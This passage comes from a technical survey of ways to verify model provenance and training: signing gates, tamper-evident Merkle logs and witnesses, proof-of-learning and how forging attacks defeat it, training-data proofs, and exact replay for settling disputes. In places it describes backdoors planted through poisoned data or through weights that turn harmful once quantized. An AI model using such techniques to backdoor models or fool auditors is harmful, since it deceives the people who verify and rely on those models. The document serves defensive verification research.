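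Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that a model must pass before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can then convert it to a safer format or obtain a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there and block it if it behaves suspiciously, for example by making unexpected network connections.

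Their position paper has no results for the gate yet, but they plan to test it on known attacks and measure delays, false alarms and how often people make exceptions to the rules. The exceptions may matter most, because few models come with good records today. A strict gate could quarantine much of what engineers want to use, giving them a strong incentive to bypass it. The gate would also let through the model with the missing medical dataset, since its paperwork is complete and every signature is valid.

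### When the signed model is not the one that runs

Even a truthful record may not apply to the model someone uses. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each round of fine-tuning, quantization or pruning requires new hashes and a new signature. If a volunteer compresses a signed model to run on laptops, the trainer's signature no longer matches, and the volunteer's signature shows only who published the new file.

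An attacker can also change a model's behaviour through files that nobody signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes releases in which the signature covers the weights but not the accompanying templates and settings, so the weights still pass verification after an attacker alters those files. Signing and checking the whole release prevents this particular attack.

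When a model has been quantized, the verifier has to connect the new weights to the old ones, and signing more files does not do this. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts the model sign a manifest covering the original weights, the quantization settings, the calibration data, the software environment, and other parts such as the tokenizer. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. For 148 of the 198 popular repositories in their survey, the original weights and any calibration data were available in principle, and only a record of the software and build environment was missing.

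Some of the missing details are small, such as the compiler setting that determines whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With the default settings, an Arm machine and an x86 machine produced different files for three of four quantization types. Changing that setting made all four match with no clear loss of quality, but as of September 2026 the changed setting was still not the default.

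The calibration data, a file of statistics showing which weights matter most, was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to recalculate one such file from the published text. None of its 186 entries matched the original, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file and include its hash in the manifest.

Sharif's draft is looser. The converter reports the error in each layer, and the verifier rejects the model if the errors are too large. This may not be enough. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to the numbers representing a single word, keeping each change below the threshold of their own statistical tests. The model's answer changed in two of three trials, and one altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

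An exact rebuild would catch those edits, but it can't detect a problem that was already in the original. A malicious trainer can prepare full-size weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. An honest volunteer who quantizes them will produce a harmful file, and every verifier who repeats the quantization will get the same hash.

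## Logs that cannot be rewritten afterwards

Anyone who holds a signing key can replace a signed record as easily as they created it. If the company's use of medical records becomes embarrassing in June, it can write a new training record, date it March and sign it, and the signature will be valid. A tamper-evident log exposes such replacements. The trainer adds each record to the log as soon as it is created, and outsiders keep just enough information to notice if an earlier entry changes.

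### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each link includes the hash of the link before it:

```
c1 = H( entry 1 )
c2 = H( c1, entry 2 )
c3 = H( c2, entry 3 )
```

If someone edits entry 1, then c1, c2 and c3 all change. Anyone who kept a copy of c3 can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches. Someone outside the company has to keep that copy, because a trainer who holds the only copy of the chain can edit entry 1 and recompute everything after it in moments.

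*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a paper about recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes together to timestamp documents. Crosby and Wallach later arranged the hashes in a tree, which makes checking much less work. To show that the first entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the operator of a chain has to supply data for each of the 999,999 entries after it, while the operator of a tree needs to supply only about 20 hashes.

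### A log of eight entries

Suppose a log has eight entries, and h1 to h8 are their hashes. The operator combines them in pairs:

```
h12   = H( h1, h2 )        h34   = H( h3, h4 )
h56   = H( h5, h6 )        h78   = H( h7, h8 )
h1234 = H( h12, h34 )      h5678 = H( h56, h78 )
root8 = H( h1234, h5678 )
```

The operator then signs root8 together with the number of entries. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, just as the trainer in the earlier example could show that document C was in a collection of four. For entry 3, the proof consists of h4, h12 and h5678, which the verifier combines with the entry to recalculate root8.

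A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the verifier saved the signed root when the log had six entries. At that point h56 had no neighbour to pair with, so it joined h1234 directly:

```
root6 = H( h1234, h56 )
```

The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier combines h1234 with h56, which should give the saved root6. The verifier then combines h56 with h78, and combines h1234 with the result, which should give root8. If both match, the first six entries are the same as before and in the same order.

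Suppose the operator has secretly edited entry 2, so the new tree has a different h1234. Sending the old value gives the wrong root8, and sending the new value gives the wrong root6. To pass both checks, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash.

### Split views and log witnesses

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs, which is called a split view or equivocation. For example, entry 5 might list the medical records in the log the operator shows an auditor but omit them in the log it shows customers. Each log is consistent with itself, so every reader gets valid proofs as long as the operator never shows the same reader both logs.

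Two readers can expose a split view by comparing their signed roots. If the roots differ for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures prove that it cheated. Most readers never contact each other, so log witnesses compare roots for them. A log witness stores the last root it countersigned. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new root and a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so a trainer can use witnesses without revealing secrets.

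The verifier has to decide how many countersignatures to require. Suppose there are five witnesses and the verifier accepts any two. The operator could show one history to two honest witnesses and a different history to two other honest witnesses, and the verifier would accept either history. If the verifier requires three, the two histories need six countersignatures, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness wouldn't do. If the verifier requires four, at least three witnesses must have signed both.

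The signatures also have to come from separate parties. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking signatures. Versions before 1.2.0 could count one log more than once, so a single compromised log could satisfy a user's requirement for confirmation from several logs.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Certificate authorities issue these certificates to confirm which cryptographic key belongs to a website, and a wrongly issued one can help an attacker impersonate the site. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) explains that the logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested.

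When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed receipt. Under its *Certificate Transparency* policy, Google Chrome looks for receipts from logs run by at least two operators. In the original 2013 design, a receipt was only a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that important logs have broken this promise several times. Hardenize points out that sending test certificates doesn't catch a malicious operator, who can publish those certificates and hide others. Chrome therefore began auditing receipts in 2021.

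Newer logs add the certificate to the tree before they return a receipt. They also publish the tree as ordinary files of 256 items each, which are cheap to store and copy. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, was spending close to a million dollars a year on cloud services for its older logs and now runs only the newer kind. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Chrome's monitoring program, which checks whether logs are available, include the certificates they should, and stay consistent.

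### Rekor and SCITT

Rekor is the public log of Sigstore, the signing service that some model publishers use. It records signatures on software and models, so developers can check it for signatures that others made in their name. This works only if they can read the log as fast as it grows. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes an attempt to monitor version 1 for misuse of one project's identity, in which the scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 uses files like those of the newer certificate logs, which made scanning about 100 times faster.

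*Rekor v2 GA* described Sigstore's plan to move users to version 2 of its log automatically. Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future, because version 2 requires changes to users' software and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more. Version 2 is running, but users have to choose it. It isn't clear how far Sigstore has got with witnessing, in which other parties countersign the log. Sigstore promised to add it soon, and NVIDIA lists it as a feature but doesn't name anyone who countersigns the public log.

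SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) extends the approach to signed statements about any product. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026, in Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. A company signs a statement and sends it to a log service. The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to the log, and returns a receipt that anyone can check offline. The final draft requires every reader to see the same history, but lets the operator choose how to ensure this. A trainer could use SCITT without waiting for a special format, because the service doesn't need to interpret the statement's contents.

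### Designing a log for a training run

Few people have applied these logs to training itself. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a 2026 talk at the OSS NA conference, still lists AI models as a future use. The closest prototype, Intel's *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), extends Rekor to store signed records of datasets, checkpoints and finished models. Each stage of development can have its own tree, which includes the root of the previous stage's tree. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, the whole system slowed training by less than 8%. Atlas depends on the log's operator being honest, so it would need witnesses to guard against a trainer that runs its own log.

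A log for a large run could contain these entries:

| When | What the trainer enters | What the trainer can't change later |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | Merkle root of the dataset, hashes of the code, configuration and starting weights, commitment to the random seed | The declared inputs |
| Every step | Hash of the batch, error, learning rate | The declared data order and training curve |
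| Every checkpoint | Hash of the weights, optimizer state and random number generator state | The declared intermediate results |
| Every intervention | What an engineer changed, and where training resumed | The declared restarts |
| After the last step | Hash of the released weights, total number of steps | The declared result |

When the engineer in the earlier example goes back from step 40,000 to step 39,500, the entries for the 500 abandoned steps stay in the log. The engineer adds an entry describing the change, and the next entries continue from step 39,500. A verifier can then follow the steps that led to the released weights.

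Some of this information is commercially sensitive. The trainer can hash each batch and each error value together with a long random string, and show the batches, values and strings only to an auditor. It can also keep the detailed log on its own servers and publish only the root. In a 67-day run, publishing a root every ten minutes would add about 9,600 entries to a public log. Outsiders could still tell from the timing of the entries when training started and roughly how it was going.

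A crash can also erase evidence if training continues before a log entry reaches the disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the delay from waiting for the disk in a program that logs the decisions of an AI safety filter. On a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, each record took about 16 milliseconds with the wait and 0.14 milliseconds without it. That delay is serious for a busy online service but small for a 67-day training run of 100,000 steps, where each step takes about 58 seconds. Grouping 100,000 records into a signed Merkle tree took another 97 milliseconds. Logging should therefore add very little time to training, although hashing the checkpoints takes longer.

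### Storing hashes and checkpoints

A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 4.9 TB per checkpoint if the weights and two running averages each use four bytes per parameter. For a run of 100,000 steps, rough storage needs would be:

| What the trainer keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Hashes of 100 checkpoints | 3.2 KB |
| An entry of 200 bytes for every step | 20 MB |
| A hash for each of a billion documents | 32 GB |
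| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 486 TB |
| A full checkpoint every 100 steps | 4.9 PB |
| A full checkpoint every step | 486 PB |

The step entries would fit on a phone, but two full checkpoints would take up about as much space as one of Let's Encrypt's old log databases, which Aas puts at 7 to 10 TB each. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a checkpoint from every 1,000th step would cost about $10,000 a month, and storing one from every step would cost almost $10 million a month. The trainer can therefore afford to keep occasional checkpoints privately and publish only their hashes.

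Hashing a 4.9 TB checkpoint on one machine at 1 GB per second would take more than an hour. But if 2,048 machines each hashed an equal share, they would finish in under three seconds, and the trainer could combine the results into one Merkle root.

A hash is useful only while someone has the data behind it. If the trainer deletes the checkpoint from step 40,000, a verifier can see that it was declared but can't examine it. The trainer and verifier therefore need to agree in advance how long to keep checkpoints and that a missing one counts as a failed check. The log can also disappear. In June, the certificate authority DigiCert postponed shutting down some old logs because a user had struggled to download them in time, according to the mailing-list thread *DigiCert* (2026).

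### Publishing entries as they are made

If the trainer publishes the whole log after training, this shows only that the trainer had written the entries by then. The trainer already knows the final weights, the test results and perhaps which datasets have caused legal trouble, and can make up earlier entries to fit. Publishing each entry immediately prevents this, because the trainer normally doesn't know the final weights when it publishes, for example, the hash of the checkpoint at step 1,000.

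Showing when an entry was made depends on someone outside the company confirming the time. A log fixes the order of its entries, but the dates may come from elsewhere. Rekor version 2, for example, relies on a separate timestamp service. If the company publishes the log's root hash only every ten minutes, it can still rewrite up to ten minutes of entries.

A timestamp also shows only that a record existed by a certain time. The trainer could do the whole run secretly in January, then publish the hashes one by one from March as though training were under way. A fresh public random number in each entry would show that the entry was new, but the checkpoint behind it could still be old. Letting a verifier supply part of the random seed on the first day is a stronger measure, because the trainer then can't know the starting weights or data order beforehand.

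### False and missing entries

Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement in a log proves only that the issuer produced it. Google likewise says that signing models and logging the signatures lets users trust a model only if the training infrastructure was trustworthy.

This matters more for training than for certificates. A website owner can recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they requested, but nobody outside the company knows which data went into step 40,000 of training. The public entry is only a hash, so readers cannot tell whether it is wrong.

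Missing entries are equally hard to notice. The trainer could fine-tune the model on medical records after closing the log, or start ten logged runs with different datasets and show customers only the most respectable one. Certificate Transparency discourages omissions by having browsers warn visitors about unlogged certificates. Customers could similarly refuse any model whose hash doesn't appear in the closing entry of a log. That would expose the later fine-tuning, because the released weights would have a different hash. Exposing the discarded runs would require the trainer to register every run under its own name before starting, so that outsiders could count them. Neither rule would reveal a run that the trainer never registered and whose weights it never released.

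### How early commitment limits a dishonest trainer

Suppose the company used medical records in 1% of its batches, logged the true batch hashes, and later denies using the records. If an auditor picks 300 steps at random and asks to see their batches, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains medical records. The company can't substitute a clean batch because its hash wouldn't match the one in the log, so it can only admit what happened or refuse to answer.

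A company that plans to lie from the start can log hashes of clean batches while training on others, and a verifier who inspects only the clean batches will find nothing wrong. But if the company logs its real checkpoints, training on the clean batches won't turn one checkpoint into the next, and a verifier who replays an affected stretch can discover the mismatch. The company has to decide where to put the false batches before it knows which stretches the verifier will choose.

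The company could try to avoid this by logging checkpoints from a second run that used clean data. It would have to pay for both runs and keep the clean one on schedule. But the released weights come from the medical run, so they wouldn't follow from the last clean checkpoint in the log. A verifier who always replays the final stretch would be checking the step where this mismatch occurs.

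## Replaying stretches between checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned the replay of stretches between checkpoints into a protocol for settling disputes over stolen models and checking work done by hired computers. In both cases, a cheat wants to avoid the computation that training requires, so the protocol aimed only to make a false record take at least as much computation to produce as an honest one. A company hiding that it trained on medical records might willingly do more computation than that, so later researchers needed a stricter test.

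### Proof-of-learning

During training, the trainer saves the weights every k steps. For every step it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier later does the following:

1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims a random start, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
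2. For each epoch, measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and pick the Q stretches with the largest movement.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen stretch and repeat its k steps.
4. Compare the replayed weights W' with the recorded weights W, and accept the stretch if

```
distance( W'(t+k), W(t+k) )  ≤  δ
```

Here δ is the tolerance, and the distance is usually the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. One failed stretch is enough to reject the whole record.

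The test in step 1 is sensitive. After an average of seven training steps on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, at least one layer no longer looked random. The larger ResNet-50 failed the test after a single step.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest movements because honest training moves the weights a little at a time, while a forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a big jump. In their experiments, the jump was so much larger than any honest step that checking only the largest step in each epoch would have found it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But a forger who knows Q may be able to keep a false stretch out of the Q largest, so Jia and colleagues suggested also replaying some random stretches.

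Keeping the record slows training very little, and most trainers already save a checkpoint every epoch. The real cost is a trade-off between the trainer's storage and the verifier's computing. The experiments used 200 epochs of 390 steps each. If the verifier replays one stretch per epoch, the protocol's formulas give these costs:

| Checkpoints per epoch | Steps in each stretch | Storage, compared with one checkpoint per epoch | Share of the run replayed |
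|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 1× | 100% |
| 10 | 39 | 10× | 10% |
| 39 | 10 | 39× | 2.6% |
| 390 | 1 | 390× | 0.26% |

With no extra storage, the verifier has to repeat the entire run. Saving the weights at 16-bit precision halves the storage in every row.

The verifier also needs the data for each stretch it replays. Over 200 epochs, replaying a tenth of each epoch would show the verifier practically every example. If a language model goes through its data only once, the verifier would see about a tenth of the examples.

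### Why the tolerance is the weak point

The tolerance has to be larger than the numerical noise in an honest replay. It also has to be smaller than the distance between two independently trained models, or the check could accept an unrelated model. Jia and colleagues measured both for ResNet-20. When they replayed single steps, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between independent models. When they replayed all 78,000 steps in one go, it was about 96%, even though the starting weights and batches were the same. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced that to 57%. Short stretches keep the noise small enough for a useful tolerance to exist.

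A forger can exploit any tolerance allowed for noise in honest replays. A fixed δ is especially risky when the weights barely move during a stretch, because a match is then very weak evidence about the data. Critics soon exploited this weakness, and *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reviews their work.

Proof-of-learning was based on the assumption that only real training could produce a series of checkpoints that passes verification. Zhang and colleagues disproved this in 2022 with false records for image classifiers, and Fang and colleagues found another way to forge records the same year. But both methods require the forger to know the tolerance in advance. Zhang's method also fails when the checkpoints are close together, and its made-up images may contain impossible pixel values. Fang's method leaves unusual settings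 in the record, which a careful verifier might notice.

A second assumption was that an update to the weights identifies the batch that caused it. Thudi and colleagues challenged this with data forging, in which the trainer keeps the real checkpoints and, without retraining the model, declares different batches that would have produced nearly the same updates. If this worked, the company could keep its model and offer false evidence that a particular patient's record was never in the training data, or claim to have deleted the record's influence on request. Thudi and colleagues proved that suitable batches exist for any tolerance above zero, but their proof assumes unlimited batch sizes and an unlimited supply of data, which a real forger doesn't have.

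### Can forged batches pass as noise?

Thudi's group and others working on data forging reported small errors, but did not compare them with the noise in honest replays. Suliman and colleagues made that comparison. They trained four models, from a network with 1,601 weights to an image classifier with 5.7 million, and recomputed each step ten times. With 32-bit numbers, the largest error in an honest replay of any model was about 0.000001. They then ran the published forging methods on the same records.

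| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forged error, compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One example | 32-bit or float16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same to 10 times as large |

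A verifier who has measured the noise properly would easily catch a trainer who replaced whole batches. The last row is more worrying because bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits, is common in large-model training. Swapping one example has little effect on the average of a large batch, and low precision adds enough noise to hide the difference.

Even then, the forger needs luck, because an example usually appears once per epoch and the forger has to replace it successfully each time. Replacing it is hardest early in training, when the model's error on the example is high and the example strongly affects the weights.

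The result depends on choosing the tolerance well, which takes experiments on the right hardware. Suliman and colleagues trained LeNet, a small digit classifier, on two types of GPU. Replaying the training gave errors of around 10⁻⁸ on the same type and around 10⁻⁷ on the other. With deterministic settings, the error was exactly zero on the same type but rose to 10⁻⁶ on the other. A verifier who calibrated the tolerance on one type of GPU could therefore reject an honest trainer who used another. Loosening the tolerance to avoid this may let some forgeries through.

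Baluta and colleagues argue for a stricter tolerance of zero, because a replay with the original seeds, software and hardware should have no error. They proved that the existing forging methods can't meet this standard, which amounts to requiring bit-exact replay. Suliman and colleagues consider the requirement reasonable for high-stakes uses such as medical models, but unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available.

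We don't yet know whether anyone could forge a batch with no error. For a simple type of network, Suliman and colleagues proved that two different examples, each used alone, never produce the same update. They also proved that different larger batches can produce the same update, but the examples they constructed weren't valid images. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible. Their measurements also cover only single steps on small models. Over hundreds of steps, noise from honest training has longer to build up, so the tolerance would have to be wider.

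### Letting the dataset choose its own order

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer should be unable to pass verification with a false dataset, even if willing to spend more than the original run cost. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier replays selected segments of training between checkpoints.

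They adopt a better acceptance test from Fang and colleagues, which divides the error by how far the weights moved:

```
         distance( replayed end, recorded end )
------------------------------------------------------   <  ε
average of the replayed and recorded distances moved
```

When the weights barely move, the permitted error shrinks too, which removes the main weakness of a fixed δ.

Several attacks depend on choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient order for the data. To prevent this, the trainer has to calculate its random seed from the dataset:

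```
seed = H( H(d1), H(d2), ..., H(dn), r )
```

Here d1 to dn are the training examples, and r is a random number the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The seed also determines which examples the trainer must leave out of training, and the verifier later uses them for comparison.

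Suppose the company trains on medical records and later removes one from the declared dataset. This changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the other examples, so the real checkpoints no longer fit the declared order. The company can try different values of r, but each gives an unrelated order, so it can only guess. No outsider has to be present when training starts, because a verifier can recalculate the seed afterwards from the hashes of the examples.

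The seed commitment requires the dataset to exist before training begins, though if data arrives in large portions, the trainer can calculate a new seed for each portion. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where some of the data is generated during training, so if a model has been through reinforcement learning, the method could verify only the stages before it.

### What a model has just seen

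To check the declared order, the verifier needs some sign that a segment's data really went into it. Replay provides this but is expensive. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign: for a while after training on an example, a model does slightly better on it than on similar text it hasn't seen. They measure this as

```
M = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example
```

where loss is the model's error. If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on a declared example is 3.1, M is 0.1. The verifier calculates M at the checkpoints before and after the segment that supposedly used the example. If the trainer really used it there, M should jump.

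Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used published checkpoints from three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. These were convenient because EleutherAI, which trained them, also published the exact data order. On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had seen the data, then gradually fell. The effect was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, it was faint in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest.

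The verifier can test the declared data order by checking whether each sampled example jumped by more than the median for the whole training set. If the order were false, about half would, and the chance of 70 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 1 in 25,000.

A similar comparison tests whether the trainer skipped some of the declared data. The verifier finds the jump that separates the lowest tenth of held-out examples from the rest. If the model trained on all of a segment's data, far fewer than a tenth of the segment's examples should fall below that value. If the trainer skipped half of them, the skipped examples will behave like held-out ones, so at least 5% of the segment will fall below it. Dividing this 5% by the 10% for held-out examples gives an upper limit of 50% on the share skipped. A high limit is a good reason to replay the segment, though it doesn't prove that the trainer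 skipped anything.

Sampling 1% of the examples was usually enough. Choi and colleagues put the cost of these tests at 1.3% of the original training cost. That would be roughly $0.8 million to $1.6 million for a training run that cost $60 million to $120 million, and the replays would cost extra.

### What the tests catch and miss

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of false record on GPT-2:

| False record | What gave it away |
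|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | A large jump in the weights, and no trace of the data from before the join |
| Made-up checkpoints between real ones | No sign of recent training on the declared data, although the held-out loss looked normal |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's declared data left out | Too many declared examples behaved like held-out ones |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | Unusually large movement of the weights, then a mismatch on replay |

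The last test added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data, all of it computer code. The recent-data test detected neither addition, because the verifier can calculate M only for examples it has. Replay detected both, as well as an addition of about 3% to the training data of the smallest Pythia model, but it works only if the verifier picks a segment where data was added.

This is the main weakness for a verifier who wants to know what the trainer left out. If the company spreads medical records throughout the run, replaying almost any segment may reveal them, as long as their effect exceeds the tolerance. But if it puts a modest number into a few segments, the weights may not move far enough to look suspicious. If two segments out of 100 contain medical records and the verifier replays five at random, there is a 90% chance of missing both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge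 that their tests can't yet detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted works or the examples needed to plant a backdoor. They describe the whole toolkit as heuristics without a proof of security.

The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat a segment, although the result doesn't have to match the original bit for bit. If that is too expensive, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could rerun the segment and save checkpoints closer together, so that the verifier could choose a shorter stretch. The trainer has to reveal its data, weights and code, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Outside that cluster, the verifier would receive only hashes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still listed both proof-of-learning and the verification of training data as unsolved.

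### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model on the customer's data. The verifier still replays the training, but it compares gradients, the calculated direction and size of change for each weight, before the training program turns them into updates. Training programs often limit or rescale large gradients, which can make a suspicious difference much smaller before it reaches the weights.

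They also replace the single distance with a set of percentiles. If a provider tampers with a few hundred weights out of millions, the total distance may hardly change, but the largest differences will stand out. A trusted party sets the limits by running the declared training on several types of GPU beforehand and measuring how much honest gradients differ. Across the ten GPUs in the study, fewer than 0.5% of honest checks failed when the training settings stayed the same. When the researchers reused the limits with different data, layers or verifier GPUs, the highest failure rate was 1.1%.

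The attacks included skipped data, outdated gradients, lower precision than promised, and an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change particular answers without exceeding them. Su and colleagues report that none of the attacks on their method succeeded. The attacker who knew the limits got past proof-of-learning and Proof-of-Training-Data in at least one setting each. Their method withstood the attacks with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, whereas proof-of-learning failed even with one at every step. On a Qwen3 language model, the wider spacing reduced the evidence the provider had to store and send by a factor of 1,996. The whole system added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial calibration.

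These results are a good reason not to rely on the older weight-distance test, but they come from the developers' own attacks. The method covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, excludes direct attacks on the optimizer state, and needs a majority of honest verifiers. In this setting, the customer supplies the dataset and wants the provider to follow instructions. If the trainer instead chooses the data and has something to hide, someone else has to set or check the limits.

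The verifiers replay only a random sample of the run, so they can miss a deviation that affects a few short stretches. Su and colleagues therefore make the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. The deposit has to be large enough that cheating doesn't pay, given the chance of being caught. That amount is manageable to work out when a provider wants to save on computing, but much harder when a company's hidden medical records might be worth more than any deposit it would agree to pay.

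## Replaying single steps exactly

If an honest replay always reproduced the recorded weights exactly, the verifier could compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. Even one swapped example in a large batch would almost certainly change the hash. But exact replay requires the trainer and the verifier to get identical numbers on different GPUs, and someone still has to decide which steps to replay.

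### Recording the ambiguous roundings

Different GPUs usually disagree only in the last few digits of a result. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits, which removes nearly all the differences. The exceptions are values that lie almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers. Here is the same problem with rounding to two decimal places:

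```
              trainer's GPU    auditor's GPU
raw value     2.3450001        2.3449999
rounded       2.35             2.34
```

Rounding has turned a tiny difference into a large one, which will spread through the rest of the run. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

The trainer records a rounding direction only for values near the halfway point and writes "ignore" for the rest, because copying every direction could introduce errors. Suppose the trainer's GPU computes 2.3400001 and the auditor's computes 2.3399999. Both values round to 2.34, but the trainer rounded down to get there, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 2.33. How near a value must be to the halfway point depends on the type of layer, because some calculations vary more between GPUs than others.

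Random numbers needed a separate fix. With the same seed, different GPUs produced identical lists of random numbers only up to 40,960 entries. In longer lists, an older GPU's numbers began to differ, so the researchers generated long lists in shorter pieces.

With both measures, every pairing of their three GPU types gave identical weights. The costs were:

| | ResNet-50, 23 million weights | GPT-2, 117 million weights |
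|---|---|---|
| Compressed rounding log for one step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Trainer's time, compared with no rounding or logging | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Auditor's time, compared with no rounding or logging | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct in one step | About 25 | About 21 |

If the baseline runs also used 64-bit arithmetic, which is very slow on these GPUs, the full overhead is higher than the table shows. The size of the log is a bigger problem. The auditor needed fewer than one in ten million of its entries, but nobody can yet predict which ones, so the trainer has to keep them all. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so the log takes up about 39 KB per token. At that rate, the log for a trillion-token run would take up about 39 petabytes, even for a model this small.

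The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the auditor's result. If n values are ambiguous, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ combinations of roundings and keep the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor. In their measurements, changing the GPU moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133. The argument holds only if the auditor copies a recorded rounding only when its own value is also near the halfway point.

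### Finding the first disagreement

Exact replay makes it possible to settle a dispute without repeating the whole run in court. The auditor first trains the model again from the declared inputs. Both parties hash their checkpoints and build a Merkle tree over the hashes. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the parties work down the tree, as in this example with 16 checkpoints:

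```
checkpoints 1-8     match     look in 9-16
checkpoints 9-12    differ    look in 9-12
checkpoints 9-10    match     look in 11-12
checkpoint 11       differs   the dispute lies between 10 and 11
```

This binary search halves the range with each comparison, so 100,000 checkpoints take about 17. A judge then loads checkpoint 10, which both parties accept, and repeats only the training that leads to checkpoint 11. The result shows which party is wrong, so an auditor can't win with a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of the tree fails the audit.

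One honest auditor is enough to expose a false run, however many others are dishonest. If the company had secretly trained on medical records, the binary search would find the first affected stretch of training. But the search saves work only for the judge. The auditor still needs all the data and has to repeat the entire run, which is realistic only for small jobs. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across several GPUs to future work.

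### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

For a large model, even a single step may be too much for a judge to recompute. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) designed Verde, a protocol that narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company building a network of untrusted computers for machine learning. A client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a judge with little computing power, possibly the client's own computer, decides which is right.

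Hashing the full training state after every step would be slow. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one hash took about 15 seconds. The providers therefore start with widely spaced checkpoints and fill in the gaps only where they need to. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps:

1. Each provider saves 100 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and sends their hashes to the referee.
2. If the hashes first differ at step 41,000, both providers rerun the 1,000 steps before it and send a hash for every tenth step.
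3. They then rerun the ten disputed steps and send a hash for each.

Each provider has repeated 1,010 steps, or about 1% of the run. Saving only 20 checkpoints at each stage would raise the repeated share to 5–6% but reduce storage for the 8-billion-weight model from a few terabytes to a few hundred gigabytes. Sending many hashes at once also takes fewer rounds of messages than a binary search.

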